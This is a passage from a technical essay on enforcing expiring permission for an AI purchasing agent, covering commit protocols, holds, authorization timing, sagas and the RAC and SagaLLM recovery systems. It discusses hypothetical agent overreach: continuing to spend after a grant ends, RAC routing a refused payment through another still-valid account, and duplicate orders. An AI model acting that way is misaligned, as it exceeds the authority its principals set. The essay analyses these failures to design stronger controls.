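Cornus and Paxos Commit even make the expiry slightly harder to enforce. In two-phase commit, the firm's coordinator can check the grant after the votes are in and abort if it has expired. In Cornus it can't, because the last yes vote commits the transaction. If the grant expires at 17:00 and the hall votes yes at 16:59:58 and the printer at 17:00:02, the firm has bought both two seconds late. Paxos Commit has the same gap, since its leader can propose an abort only for a participant that hasn't declared its own choice. The firm can close the gap by joining as a participant, voting last, and voting yes only if the grant is still valid. Gray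 and Lamport's model already allows this, because it counts a client that ends the transaction as a participant.

### Why a hall offers no prepare step

All of these protocols place heavy demands on a participant. After voting yes, the hall would have to keep the room free until somebody else's software answered, so a customer could stop it from letting the room on a Saturday by switching off a server. Zhao, Kart and colleagues, in *A Reservation-based Extended Transaction Protocol for Coordination of Web Services*, object to classical distributed transactions because they lock data in other companies' databases in this way. The textbook version also assumes that a machine either works correctly or stops, which is reasonable inside one company's data centre but a lot to assume about every customer's agent.

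Halls, airlines and restaurants commonly offer holds, however, and a hold can serve much the same purpose as a yes vote. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) builds a protocol on such holds, known as *try, confirm or cancel*. In the try step, the agent asks each service for a reservation and gets back a web link and an expiry time. When it has all the reservations it needs, it gives the links to a coordinator, which confirms each of them. If one of the reservations fails, the coordinator can cancel the others or let them lapse. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes a commercial version.

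The services don't need any information about one another or the wider task. The hall just receives a customer's reservation for a room and then a confirmation. Confirming twice has the same effect as confirming once, so a coordinator that crashes halfway can go through its list of links again.

Holds differ from two-phase commit mainly in what happens when no further message arrives. In two-phase commit, a hall that has voted yes must wait indefinitely, but a hall that has granted a hold may release the room at a time everyone knew beforehand. This suits a grant that expires. If the printer had also offered a hold, the agent could have had both reservations by 16:50 and confirmed them a minute later. If it had failed to confirm by 17:00:00, the firm could have let both holds lapse. It would have owed nothing, and the agent would not have needed permission to cancel anything.

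Pardon and Pautasso largely leave security aside and assume that anyone who has been given the link can use it. The hall's link would then work until 18:00, an hour after the grant ended, and an agent that kept a copy could still book the hall at 17:30. The firm's coordinator should therefore keep the links to itself and check the grant before confirming, or the hall should check the grant.

### How long the holds must last

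Suppose the printer's hold runs to 17:30 and the hall's to 18:00, and the agent's permission expires before it has confirmed either. Someone at the firm notices, renews the permission, and has the coordinator confirm both at 17:45. The hall accepts. The printer's server returns a 404 "not found" error, because it gave the slot to another customer at 17:30. The firm has now booked a hall for $6,000 but has no displays for it.

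Pardon and Pautasso's coordinator reports such a result as a conflict, lists what it could and couldn't confirm, and leaves a person to sort it out. If both holds had lapsed, it would have reported "not found" for the whole transaction, which may be just as disappointing but is at least all or nothing. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that the coordinator may decline to confirm anything when the holds are too close to lapsing, but this leaves the cutoff to be decided.

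Let *h* be the time at which the first of the holds lapses and *c* the time at which the coordinator starts confirming. Let *w* be the longest it may need to get every confirmation accepted, including retries, a restart after a crash and any difference between the clocks. The last confirmation might arrive as late as *c* + *w*, and by then no hold may have lapsed. The coordinator should therefore go ahead only if

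*c* + *w* < *h*.

If *w* is five minutes and the printer's hold ends at 17:30, the coordinator has to start confirming before 17:25. By 17:45 the printer's hold has expired, so the coordinator should confirm nothing and let the hall's hold lapse too.

The same condition shows what to ask for when taking a hold. If *D* is the latest time at which the firm might still decide to confirm, a hold taken at time *t* has to last longer than

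*D* + *w* − *t*.

The right value of *D* depends on what the services accept after the grant ends and on whether anyone might renew it.

| Latest decision to confirm | Hall's hold, from 16:40 | Printer's hold, from 16:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 16:55, if every confirmation must arrive before the grant ends | Over 20 minutes | Over 10 minutes |
| 17:00, if the services accept late confirmations of a decision made in time | Over 25 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
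| 17:45, if someone may renew the permission until then | Over 70 minutes | Over 60 minutes |

The hall's 80-minute hold is long enough in every row. The printer's 40-minute hold is long enough in the first two rows but too short in the third, which is the case that went wrong. The firm could have asked the printer for a longer hold, and Pardon and Pautasso mention that a service might sell one. It could also have told its staff that any renewal after 17:25 would come too late for the existing holds. Asking for very long holds everywhere is less attractive, because the hall and the printer turn other customers away while a hold lasts.

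Confirming the hold that lapses first before the others also helps. At 17:45 the coordinator would then have received the printer's refusal before booking the hall, and could have stopped. This order takes no extra work, but it doesn't replace the time limit, because a later confirmation can also fail. And *w* is only an estimate. If the printer confirms at 17:24 and the hall's server goes down until 18:10, the firm will have ordered displays for a hall it no longer holds.

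## Choosing when permission is checked

The coordinator checks the grant just before confirming a hold, but the firm could also have someone check it once when the agent starts, before each step, or for as long as a step's effects continue. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) treats this choice as a governance decision, not a purely technical one.

Suppose the hall's service starts processing the payment at 17:00:03, and the hall, the printer and the firm's software all apply whichever rule the firm picks.

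| When the check happens | What goes ahead | What the check stops | What the firm may have to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at 16:40 | All four steps | Nothing | Nothing |
| Before the agent sends each request | Hold, displays, payment | Invitations | Hall and displays, for $1,500 |
| When each service acts on a request | Hold, displays | Payment, invitations | Displays, for $1,200 |
| At commit, when the invitations are ready at 17:05 | Nothing permanently | The whole task | Hall and displays, for $1,500 |
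| Throughout | Hold and displays until 17:00:00 | Payment, invitations | Displays, for $1,200 |

The firm gets its event only if nobody checks permission after 16:40, which amounts to ignoring the deadline. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* says that checking at each access is correct, but warns that it can stop work midway and force a partial rollback. That happens here wherever the check takes place. The firm is left with a hall but no guests if its own software checks before sending, and with displays but no hall if the hall checks on receipt, five seconds later.

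The check at commit is expensive because the hall and the printer have already acted. If the firm's software had held back its requests to them, as Cordon does, the same check would have cost nothing.

### Trusted and safe transactions

Database researchers have formalized these rules. *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of Bob, a salesman. A customer database confirms that he works for the company and covers a certain region, and issues him a credential for reading data. The company then moves him to another region and revokes his old assignment. Bob shows the read credential to the inventory database, which lets him in because it hasn't yet received the company's new policy.

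The researchers call the evidence behind each such decision a *proof of authorization*. It consists of the request, the server handling it, the policy that server applies, the time, and the credentials the user presents. The proof is valid if the credentials are genuine, have not expired or been revoked, and satisfy the policy.

A transaction is *trusted* if all its proofs are valid and the servers' policies are consistent. It is *safe* if it also meets the database's rules for correct data, such as a ban on negative stock. Only a safe transaction may commit, and an unsafe one has to roll back.

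The papers define two levels of policy consistency. *View consistency* means that all servers in the transaction use the same version of the policy. *Global consistency* means that they all use the latest version. Suppose the firm moves its deadline from 17:00 to 16:45 and publishes the change as version 4 of its policy. If the hall and the printer both still have version 3, they are view consistent, and both would accept an order at 16:50. Global consistency would require them to get version 4 first.

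Iskander, Trainor and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions*, develop and test four ways to time the proofs:

- *Deferred*: the servers evaluate every proof at commit and none before.
- *Punctual*: each server evaluates its proof when it handles a request, and all of them do so again at commit.
- *Incremental punctual*: each server evaluates its proof when it handles a request, and the transaction aborts if the servers' policy versions don't match.
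- *Continuous*: each new request makes the servers evaluate the earlier proofs again, and servers with an old policy update it.

Suppose the hold, the displays and the payment form one transaction. The hall's server evaluates the proof for the payment at 16:59:59, and the coordinator is ready to commit at 17:00:03. With view consistency, the four methods would give these results, using the 2011 paper's formulas for the largest number of proofs the servers may have to evaluate:

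| Method | Last check of the grant | Purchase | Proofs for 3 requests | Proofs for 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 17:00:03 | Rolled back | 5 | 99 |
| Punctual | 17:00:03 | Rolled back | 8 | 149 |
| Incremental punctual | 16:59:59 | Goes through | 3 | 50 |
| Continuous | 16:59:59 | Goes through | 6 | 1,275 |

Here, continuous proofs let through a purchase that deferred proofs would stop, although the papers rank continuous proofs as the strictest method. With view consistency, the incremental and continuous methods end with plain two-phase commit, because the servers have already agreed on a policy version. But a grant that expires at 17:00:00 doesn't change the policy's version number, so checking a master server for the latest version at commit, as global consistency requires, wouldn't reveal the expiry either. Of the four incremental and continuous variants in the 2011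 formulas, only continuous proofs with global consistency add a fresh evaluation at commit. A firm that adopted one of the other three would need to add its own check of the clock.

The definition of a trusted transaction also fits the printer poorly. Nothing in a database transaction is final before commit, so the database can reasonably discard a change if permission has ended by then. The printer treats the order as final at 16:50, when the agent still had permission. Cancelling it because the coordinator finished at 17:00:03 would cost $1,200 without correcting any unauthorized act. The firm should check the grant at the step's commitment point if the step takes effect immediately, or at release if the firm's software can hold the step back.

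### Two-phase validation commit

Iskander and colleagues propose *two-phase validation commit*, which extends two-phase commit by adding permission to the vote. The coordinator asks all participants to prepare, and each one reports whether its data rules hold, whether its proofs are valid, and which policy versions it used.

If any participant reports a problem with its data, the coordinator aborts. Otherwise it compares the policy versions. If the versions match, it commits if every proof is valid and aborts otherwise. If they differ, it tells the participants with older versions to update, re-evaluate their proofs and report again.

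The version numbers are needed because an approval can be based on outdated rules. In the example with the moved deadline, the hall might approve the payment at 16:50 under version 3 while the printer already has version 4. The coordinator would detect the mismatch and have the hall update to version 4, and the hall would then find that the grant had ended at 16:45.

With *n* participants and *r* rounds of voting, the protocol needs 2*n* + 2*nr* messages, including acknowledgements. One round takes 4*n* messages, the same as plain two-phase commit. View consistency needs at most two rounds, but global consistency could in theory need any number if someone keeps publishing new policies during the vote.

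The firm's coordinator still has to do its own final check of the grant before it commits, because a proof that was valid when the hall voted may be out of date by then.

### A simulation without a refusal

Iskander and colleagues measured the overhead of these methods using 38 Mac Mini computers, running 1,000 transactions for each combination of settings. Short transactions had 8 to 15 database operations on up to five servers, and long ones had 31 to 50 on up to 25. They tested a local network, then imitated a long-distance one by delaying messages a further 75 milliseconds.

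Deferred proofs took practically the same time as two-phase commit with no permission checks. Punctual proofs were slightly slower because each local check took 3 to 5 milliseconds. Continuous proofs were slower still, and incremental punctual proofs were the slowest, especially when policies changed often.

The researchers calculated the average time for incremental punctual proofs as

*t* = (*t_f* + *t_s*)*P* + *t_s*(1 − *P*) = *t_s* + *P t_f*,

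where *t_s* is the time for a successful run, *t_f* the time for an aborted one, and *P* the probability of a policy update. Each update wastes one attempt, after which the transaction runs again and succeeds. If the grant had expired, the second attempt would fail as well.

That case never came up, because the researchers assumed that every proof would turn out valid, so no credential lapsed in any run. Transactions could abort only because policy versions differed, and with deferred, punctual or continuous proofs they always committed. The simulation shows that checking permission adds little time, but it does not measure the effects of a refusal. This omission favours deferred proofs most, since they find a problem only after all the work is done, and the paper warns that rolling it back could take a lot of work. For the firm, $1,500 in cancellation charges matters far more than a few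 milliseconds.

The researchers' advice on choosing a method is more useful here than their timings. They recommend punctual proofs for a university's event-registration system, where users, like the purchasing agent, need to see results partway through to decide what to do next. In the 2011 paper, they prefer continuous proofs for long transactions during which policies are likely to change, since these proofs can catch a problem before more work is done.

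### Checking during use

Even with continuous proofs, a system checks permission only when a new request arrives. *Usage control*, a model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu set out in 2004, lets a system check permission before access, keep checking during it, and end the access if a condition no longer holds. The system can also update facts about the user as a result of the access, such as the credit left in an account.

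This works well for a video stream or a rented server, where stopping leaves little to clean up, but less well for the launch event. The hall could release its hold at 17:00:00, but a payment happens all at once and can't be stopped partway. A printer that stopped cutting at five would have half-finished boards and could still claim its $1,200.

Amazon's file storage service, S3, follows the opposite rule for signed links, which let anyone who has them fetch or upload a file until a set time. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, S3 checks the expiry when the request is made, so a download that begins just before the deadline continues past it. If the connection drops and the program tries to restart the download after the deadline, it fails.

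Under this rule, the hall would accept a payment request that arrived at 16:59:59, however long its bank took to process the payment. If the agent got no answer and sent the same request again at 17:00:05, the hall would refuse it. The rule is easy to state and the other side can predict it, which matters when money is involved. But the firm has to accept that some effects will occur after five.

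The expiry time on an S3 link is also only an upper limit. The link stops working earlier if the credential used to sign it expires or is revoked. AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* adds that the signer must still have sufficient permission when S3 processes the request. S3 therefore checks both the link's deadline and the signer's current permission, but it does so at the start of the transfer.

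### Permits for single actions

Several proposals from 2026 have the agent's software request permission for each action, stating the actual amounts and recipients, rather than rely on a token issued earlier. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) describes one in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Saha submitted it as an individual, and the organisation has not endorsed it or adopted it as a standard.

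Under AADP, the software that would carry out an action first sends the details to a decision service. The service checks the firm's rules, the remaining budget and any human approval, reserves the money, records its decision and returns a permit. The software then acts and sends exactly one report of the result. A permit covers one attempt and may carry a deadline, called `execute_within`, after which it is void.

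The firm could set that deadline to 17:00:00 for the hall payment. If its software wasn't ready to send the payment until 17:00:01, the software would have to report it as not attempted. A manager's approval wouldn't override the deadline. If the manager approved the payment at 16:58 and the agent resumed at 17:01, the decision service would have to evaluate the action again.

The protocol creates two problems for work that is half finished at the deadline. An undo needs its own permit, which the service would refuse once the grant had ended. The service must also release the reserved budget if no report has arrived by the permit's deadline. The agent sent $6,000 at 16:59:58 and had received no response by 17:00:00. Unless its software reported the uncertain result in those two seconds, the service would free the $6,000 even though the payment might still go through, and another agent sharing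 the budget could spend it again.

AADP also assumes that the decision service and the software carrying out the action belong to one trusted domain. The current version has no permit that the hall could verify itself. The firm can therefore control when its software sends the payment, but AADP does not check the request again once it has been sent. Saha plans a signed permit for such cases.

### Closing the gap before the effect

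A permission check immediately before an action can still come too early. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) notes that something can change between the comparison and the write, so the two have to form a single atomic step. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) does this with a single-use permit, which the program that produces the effect verifies and uses up at the moment of the effect. An outside recipient can do the same if it redeems the permit before acting and if repeating the action does no harm.

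For the launch event, the hall's server would redeem the firm's permit as it recorded the payment. If someone revoked the permit before then, the payment would fail, while a later revocation would be too late to stop it. Expiry is harder to order because no message arrives at 17:00:00 for the server to place before or after the payment. The hall and the firm have to agree which moment counts, such as when the server receives the request or when it records the payment, and whose clock measures it.

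Version numbers don't measure elapsed time, which is a weakness here as it is in two-phase validation commit. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each request carries an *authority epoch*, a number that goes up when a reauthorization changes what the agent may do. The enforcing service refuses requests with an out-of-date number. To use this number for expiry, the firm would have to either trigger a reauthorization at 17:00:00 and make sure the services received the new number, or have the services check the clock separately.

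*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that even when a grant is valid, another agent may already have spent the amount authorized for a task, or an earlier attempt may already have completed the purchase. If two of the firm's agents each saw $3,000 left at 16:55, both could spend it. The paper proposes checking the remaining amount and reserving it in one indivisible step, much as permission should be checked together with the effect.

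### What a known deadline makes possible

The 2011 paper's credential test separates expiry from revocation. Any server with a reliable clock can check expiry by comparing the credential's expiry time with the current time. To check for revocation, the server has to ask the issuer, and the answer may be out of date a second later.

A firm can deal with sudden revocation mainly by limiting how much the agent does between permission checks. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports an analysis by Parakhin, who found that the number of unauthorized operations under a time-limited token grows with the agent's speed times the token's lifetime. An agent that makes one request a second with a token good for another 15 minutes could make 900 requests after losing its permission. Requiring a new check after every ten requests would cap the number at ten, however fast the agent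 worked. Parakhin reports a 120-fold reduction in unauthorized operations from counting requests this way.

A limit on requests may never trigger a check on a slow agent, though. The purchasing agent takes only four steps all afternoon, so it would never reach a limit of ten. Surapani and colleagues propose that a check consider both the number of actions so far and several measures of time, including the token's lifetime, the task's lifetime and the time of the last policy check.

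If the firm had revoked the grant without warning at 16:55, a check at 16:50 could not have kept the agent from ordering the displays. A later check could have stopped only the payment and the invitations. With an expiry fixed at 17:00:00, the agent could have seen the problem at 16:40, because the invitations were due at 17:05, five minutes after the grant expired.

Iskander's four methods check whether permission is valid now. When the deadline is known, the agent's software can also check whether the grant will still be valid when each remaining step is due. That check would have been easy at 16:40, and the firm could then have extended the grant, moved the invitations to 16:55 or called off the event before the agent spent any money. The software would have to repeat the check whenever the agent changed its plan, and allow for slow replies. The hall would still need to check the grant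 when it recorded the payment, because the firm might revoke the grant before five and a payment sent on time might arrive late.

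## Undoing finished steps with compensating actions

A check that stops the agent at 17:00:00 doesn't affect the boards the printer is already cutting. The firm can only cancel the order, ask the hall for a refund and pay the charges, because it can't restore the earlier state from a log as a database would.

### How a saga works

Long database transactions hold on to data and keep shorter ones waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones that commit separately. Each step, T₁ to Tₙ, has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. The database system then guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensations make up for those that did. If the first j steps have finished and the next one fails, the whole run is

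T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Compensating actions run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. An agent that booked a hall and then hired a sound engineer for it should cancel the engineer before the hall.

This is *backward recovery*. In *forward recovery*, the software resumes the task and finishes it. To do that, it needs a *save point*, a lasting record of how far the work had got. The two can be combined. If a firm had a save point after the hall payment and its printer then turned down the job, it could undo only the steps after the save point and try another printer.

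Forward recovery is harder with an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. *AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud software that stores the result of each finished step and returns it when the program runs again. But an agent that runs again may pick a different printer, and then the stored result belongs to an order that is no longer in the plan. Microsoft's *Tutorial 11 — Saga Orchestration* describes a library for agents that saves a checkpoint when a step achieves its goal. The library's public preview stores these checkpoints but doesn't yet use them to skip steps, so its plan for resuming a task lists every step again, including the $3,000 order.

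A saga also gives up *isolation*, which means that nobody outside a transaction sees its unfinished work. Suppose another of the firm's agents sees the hall booking at 16:59:59 and orders catering for that address. If the first agent then gets the hall refunded, the catering order stands. *Mnemosyne* (2026) lists this as one way AI-generated workflows fail, and proposes a gate that checks every action an AI system suggests, compensations included, before the system accepts it. Trofimov and Novikov add that the harm doesn't depend on whether the later step is reversible. If invitations name a room reserved by a branch of the work that is later cancelled, the guests have the wrong address even if the firm could recall the invitations.

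### Why a compensation can fail

Cancelling the displays is a new request to the printer, with its own price. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes that a compensation has its own permissions and dependencies, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence of the original action. The printer's server may be down, the hall's 24 hours may have passed, or the agent's credential may have expired. If the printer bought special board for the job, cancelling the order doesn't return the board to its supplier.

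Compensating for something that never happened is also a mistake. If the $6,000 never reached the hall, a refund would give the firm money it hadn't paid. Trofimov and Novikov therefore object to any unconditional refund while the outcome is unknown. They would accept a refund tool that looks up the payment itself and pays out only if it finds it.

Outside services give the firm little help with undoing finished steps. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), when an agent triggers a payment by mistake, its operator has only an identifier that prevents duplicates and whatever compensation the service offers. The paper proposes that services accept one identifier for a whole task and revert everything that carries it. It also raises the question of whether tentative changes could cancel automatically when they expire, much as the hall's hold does, without cutting off legitimate work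 that takes hours.

### Putting the steps in a better order

The firm can reduce the cost of undoing before the agent starts. In the original order, the agent buys the displays first and pays for the hall second. If it paid for the hall first and waited for confirmation before ordering the displays, the costs would be:

| The grant ends after | Cost of undoing, original order | Cost of undoing, hall paid first |
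|---|---|---|
| The hold | $0 | $0 |
| The first paid step | $1,200 | $300 |
| Both paid steps | $1,500 | $1,500 |

If there is a 10% chance that the grant ends between the two paid steps, the change saves 0.1 × $900 = $90 on average. For a longer task, let cᵢ be the cost of undoing step i. If the grant ends after k steps, undoing them costs c₁ + … + cₖ. Running the steps in increasing order of cᵢ minimizes this sum for every k, assuming that the steps don't depend on one another and that their order doesn't change the prices.

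It also assumes that somebody does the undoing. If nobody claims the refund within 24 hours, the firm loses $6,000 on a hall, whereas forgotten displays would cost it $3,000. Let r be the chance that nobody acts in time. The expected loss after one paid step is then

hall first: 300(1 − r) + 6,000r
displays first: 1,200(1 − r) + 3,000r.

Paying for the hall first is better only if r is below about 23%. The original order might be better for a firm whose agent loses all permission at exactly 17:00 on a Friday, with no one else assigned to the task.

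The invitations need separate treatment because no payment can undo them. The usual advice is to start with the steps that can be undone, then run a single deciding step, which engineers call the *pivot*, and follow it only with steps that the software can repeat until they succeed. If a step fails before the pivot, the software undoes the steps already finished, but once the pivot has succeeded, it continues until the task is complete. For the launch event, the pivot is the first invitation to reach a guest. The other 199 can follow as repeatable steps, provided a second attempt doesn't send anyone a duplicate.

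Microsoft's tutorial gives the simpler rule of putting irreversible actions last, which is enough when there is only one. If the firm also wanted to issue a press release, either the release or the invitations would have to go first, and the second might fail. The pivot rule would require the second to be something the software can safely keep retrying. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the safeguard that the policy must explicitly authorise any action that nothing can compensate for. An approval for any other action with side effects must include an instruction for compensating it.

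The pivot has to come early enough to leave time for retries before the grant expires, because retrying also requires permission. If sending all the invitations could take ten minutes with retries, the first has to go out by 16:50. The firm's plan sends them at 17:05, after the grant has ended, so the saga can't reach the pivot and can only run backward.

### Undoing from outside the agent

Programmers often put compensating actions in the same program that does the work. Heisterberg and colleagues tested what happens to these actions when that program stops partway through. They used a trip-booking program with a payment and a confirmation email, and made the outside services fail one at a time, either by refusing a call or by killing the program during the call. The version with handwritten compensations undid its finished steps after a refusal, except for emails it had already sent. It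 undid nothing after a kill, because the compensation code had stopped running too.

The paper's own system, AtomicFaaS, records each outgoing call in a separate log before sending it. After a failure, a second program reads the log and issues the cancellations from a shared catalogue. The system holds emails back until the work has succeeded. In every failure tested, it undid all the actions that could be compensated. The programmer no longer had to write the compensations, which had lengthened the program from 56 lines to 93. Each call took about a millisecond longer.

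An expired credential puts the purchasing agent in much the same position as the killed program, since it may have identified exactly what to cancel but be unable to cancel it. A separate program could still act if it had its own credential and the firm had authorised it to cancel. The test makes this look easier than it is because it used imitation services that accepted every cancellation and charged nothing. The prototype also can't undo a call that was in progress when the program stopped if the cancellation needs a value from the missing reply. The hall payment may be such a case, because the hall might require a payment number that it never sent.

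### SagaLLM

A catalogue works when somebody has written down how to undo each action. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) have a language model work out the compensations for each task. People first settle the plan, such as a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. The model then generates a workflow in which every step has one agent to carry it out and another to compensate for it. The system checks the workflow, including the compensations, and revises it until it passes.

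While the trip is under way, SagaLLM records the bookings, the inputs and results of each step, and the dependencies between steps. A separate validation agent checks the results. If the return flight fails, the system uses the recorded dependencies to find the affected bookings, compensates for them in reverse order, and replans that part of the trip. It returns to the human planners only if it can't find a plan within the limits.

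Chang and Geng tried this on four scheduling problems in March 2025, with models that are no longer current. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1, working alone, made a new plan that had Pat leave for the airport at about 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM is meant to prevent this by recording finished actions permanently in a log. The purchasing agent would need the same protection if someone renewed its grant at 17:30, because it might order the displays again if it lost track of the 16:50 order.

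These results provide little evidence about undoing purchases. In the scheduling problems, compensating means removing an entry from a timetable, and no hotel charges a fee or refuses a cancellation. The paper describes individual cases and doesn't measure how often the generated compensations work. Chang and Geng leave formal verification of the compensation code to future work.

### Robust Agent Compensation

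In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue that planning every recovery in advance takes a lot of resources and that a model shouldn't be in charge of recovery. RAC sits between an existing agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC goes through the log backward and compensates for everything in it. It then adds a summary of its actions to the agent's context so the agent can continue from there.

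The procedure is fixed, but it still requires specifying that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight" and where to find the booking number. A developer can do this in the agent's settings or in the tool's description, using a field that Perera and colleagues propose adding to the Model Context Protocol. Otherwise RAC queries a language model for this information, as it did in most of the experiments. *POLAR* describes a related system, STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

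Perera and colleagues claim that on complex problems RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) than recovery run by a language model. They compared it with SagaLLM on customer-service tasks and on planning problems. These are some of the results:

| Task | Success, RAC | Success, SagaLLM | Seconds, RAC / SagaLLM | Thousand tokens, RAC / SagaLLM |
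|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customers | 97% | 97% | 50 / 76 | 77 / 80 |
| Retail customers | 100% | 98% | 22 / 65 | 66 / 71 |
| Telecom customers | 99% | 100% | 58 / 32 | 176 / 100 |
| Wedding travel with the accident | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 32 / 463 | 33 / 56 |
| Machines that fail temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 18 / 532 | 9 / 71 |
| Machines that fail for good | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 58 / 202 | 76 / 80 |
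| Three flights, the third always fails | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 74 / 173 | 189 / 95 |

RAC was at least 1.5 times as fast as SagaLLM in every row except telecom. The claim about tokens holds in only two of the seven rows, and RAC used nearly twice as many tokens as SagaLLM for telecom and the three flights. In telecom, a system could also succeed by handing the customer to a human. RAC completed 99% of those tasks itself and SagaLLM 2%, which partly explains RAC's weaker results there. On four other planning problems, SagaLLM used roughly 6 to 26 times as many tokens as RAC. But a plain agent without either system also solved all four, often with fewer tokens than RAC, so much of that saving probably comes from not planning everything in advance.

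Another weakness of the comparison with SagaLLM is that Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code themselves, because they couldn't get it to run and its authors didn't reply. They also ran each planning problem only three times per system. When they let the repaired SagaLLM run without limits in the case where machines fail permanently, it replanned ten times, carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before giving up. Such waste is a real danger of replanning, though the repairs may have contributed to it here.

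The three-flight task most closely resembles the firm's problem, because the agent has to cancel two good bookings when the last one fails. Cancelling two flights would have been enough, but the results list 15 compensations for RAC. A fixed undo procedure did not make this task reliable. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three attempts, as did SagaLLM and both versions of the plain agent. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucination was the cause.

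### When RAC finds no way to undo a step

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is correct for a tool that looks up the hall's opening hours, but not for the one that emails the invitations. RAC would find no tool that unsends email, so it would skip that step and finish the rollback, and the 200 guests would still expect a party.

Perera and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of a print command. If RAC stopped with an error because it couldn't find an "unprint" command, it would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. They also point out that no compensation system can undo an action that has no compensation. That is true, but the firm could still write to the guests if it knew there was a problem. Zhai and colleagues separate actions that change nothing from actions that can't be undone, while RAC's assumption merges the two.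 The mistake could be common. More than half of the tools that Waghmare and Sufi found to change anything were labelled irreversible, and RAC would treat any of these as harmless if it found no compensation for it.

Microsoft's library does the reverse, marking any finished step without an undo as a failed compensation and passing the whole saga to a person. This would catch the invitations, but it would also flag the opening hours step unless somebody had given it a dummy undo. The firm can avoid both errors by labelling each tool as having no effect, a known undo, or an effect that nobody can undo. Unlabelled tools should count as the last kind until someone has checked them. Perera and colleagues mention, as future work, letting users decide through a setting or asking a model.

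Judging by its published procedure, RAC's error handling would cause further trouble at the deadline. Perera and colleagues tested breakdowns and rejected bookings, not expired permission. If the hall refused the payment at 17:00:03 because the grant had ended, RAC might retry it, then ask a model for another way to pay. If an alternative worked, perhaps through an account whose token was still valid, the payment would go through despite the deadline. If none worked, RAC would start cancelling earlier steps, and the printer might refuse because the credential had expired. In the published procedure, the first failed compensation ends the rollback, so earlier steps in the log are not undone. If the agent had paid for the hall before the printer, RAC would stop at the printer and never request the hall's refund. Microsoft's library continues with the remaining steps and lists those it couldn't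 undo, which is safer when the refunds don't depend on one another.

### Finishing or undoing at five o'clock

Undoing can do more harm than finishing. The hall and the displays together cost $9,000. If the finished event is worth V to the firm and undoing costs U, finishing is better for the firm when V − 9,000 > −U, or V > 9,000 − U.

| Paid for when the grant ends | Cost of undoing | Still to spend | Finishing is better if the event is worth more than |
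|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Hall | $300 | $3,000 | $8,700 |
| Displays | $1,200 | $6,000 | $7,800 |
| Both | $1,500 | $0 | $7,500 |

An event worth $8,000 would not have justified starting, but once the firm has paid for both, it should go ahead. This assumes the remaining steps will succeed. If they might fail, the firm should also count the higher cost of undoing the finished steps later.

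The table also omits the purpose of the deadline, which was to stop the agent from spending. If only the displays have been ordered, finishing means spending another $6,000 after the deadline. Cancelling commits the firm only to a charge it accepted with the order. Undoing is therefore the better default as long as the remaining steps involve new money or new choices, the charges are small, and nobody outside the firm has begun to rely on the event.

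After the pivot, finishing usually does less harm than undoing. Suppose the invitations had started at 16:58 and 120 had gone out by 17:00. Cancelling the hall would leave 120 people with invitations to an event with no venue, and some may already have bought train tickets, which the hall's refund would not cover. Sending the other 80 invitations costs nothing and requires no new decision, but the agent can send them only if the firm has allowed for this in the grant.

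The agent could also leave the choice to a person. Undoing the booking is hard to reverse, since the hall may rent the room to someone else minutes after it refunds the firm. If the payment went through at 16:59:58, the refund stays available until the same time the next day, so someone at the firm can decide in the morning. The firm has less time to decide about the displays, because the printer keeps cutting boards all evening and is unlikely to accept a cancellation for those it has finished.

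## Retrying when the outcome is unknown

The firm can ask for its refund in the morning only if the hall took the money. At 17:00:00 the agent doesn't know whether the hall did, because it sent the $6,000 two seconds earlier and has had no reply. At least four sequences of events could explain the missing reply, and they call for different next steps.

| What happened to the payment | If the firm still wants the hall | If the firm wants to back out |
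|---|---|---|
| The hall never received it | Pay | Do nothing |
| The hall refused it, and the refusal got lost | Fix the cause, then pay | Do nothing |
| The hall took the money, and the reply got lost | Do nothing | Ask for a refund |
| The hall is still processing it | Wait | Ask the hall to stop it, or wait and ask for a refund |

The agent learns from a timeout only how long it has gone without a reply, which is the same in all four cases. Another minute without a reply makes it less likely that the hall is still processing the payment, but the agent still can't tell whether the request was lost on the way to the hall or the reply was lost on the way back. Stripe's payment documentation, *Advanced error handling*, points out that a restored connection doesn't show whether the original request succeeded either.

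If the agent pays again when the hall already had the money, the firm will have paid $12,000 for the hall and spent $15,000 in total under a $12,000 grant. If the agent wrongly assumes that the first payment arrived, the firm loses the hall at 18:00.

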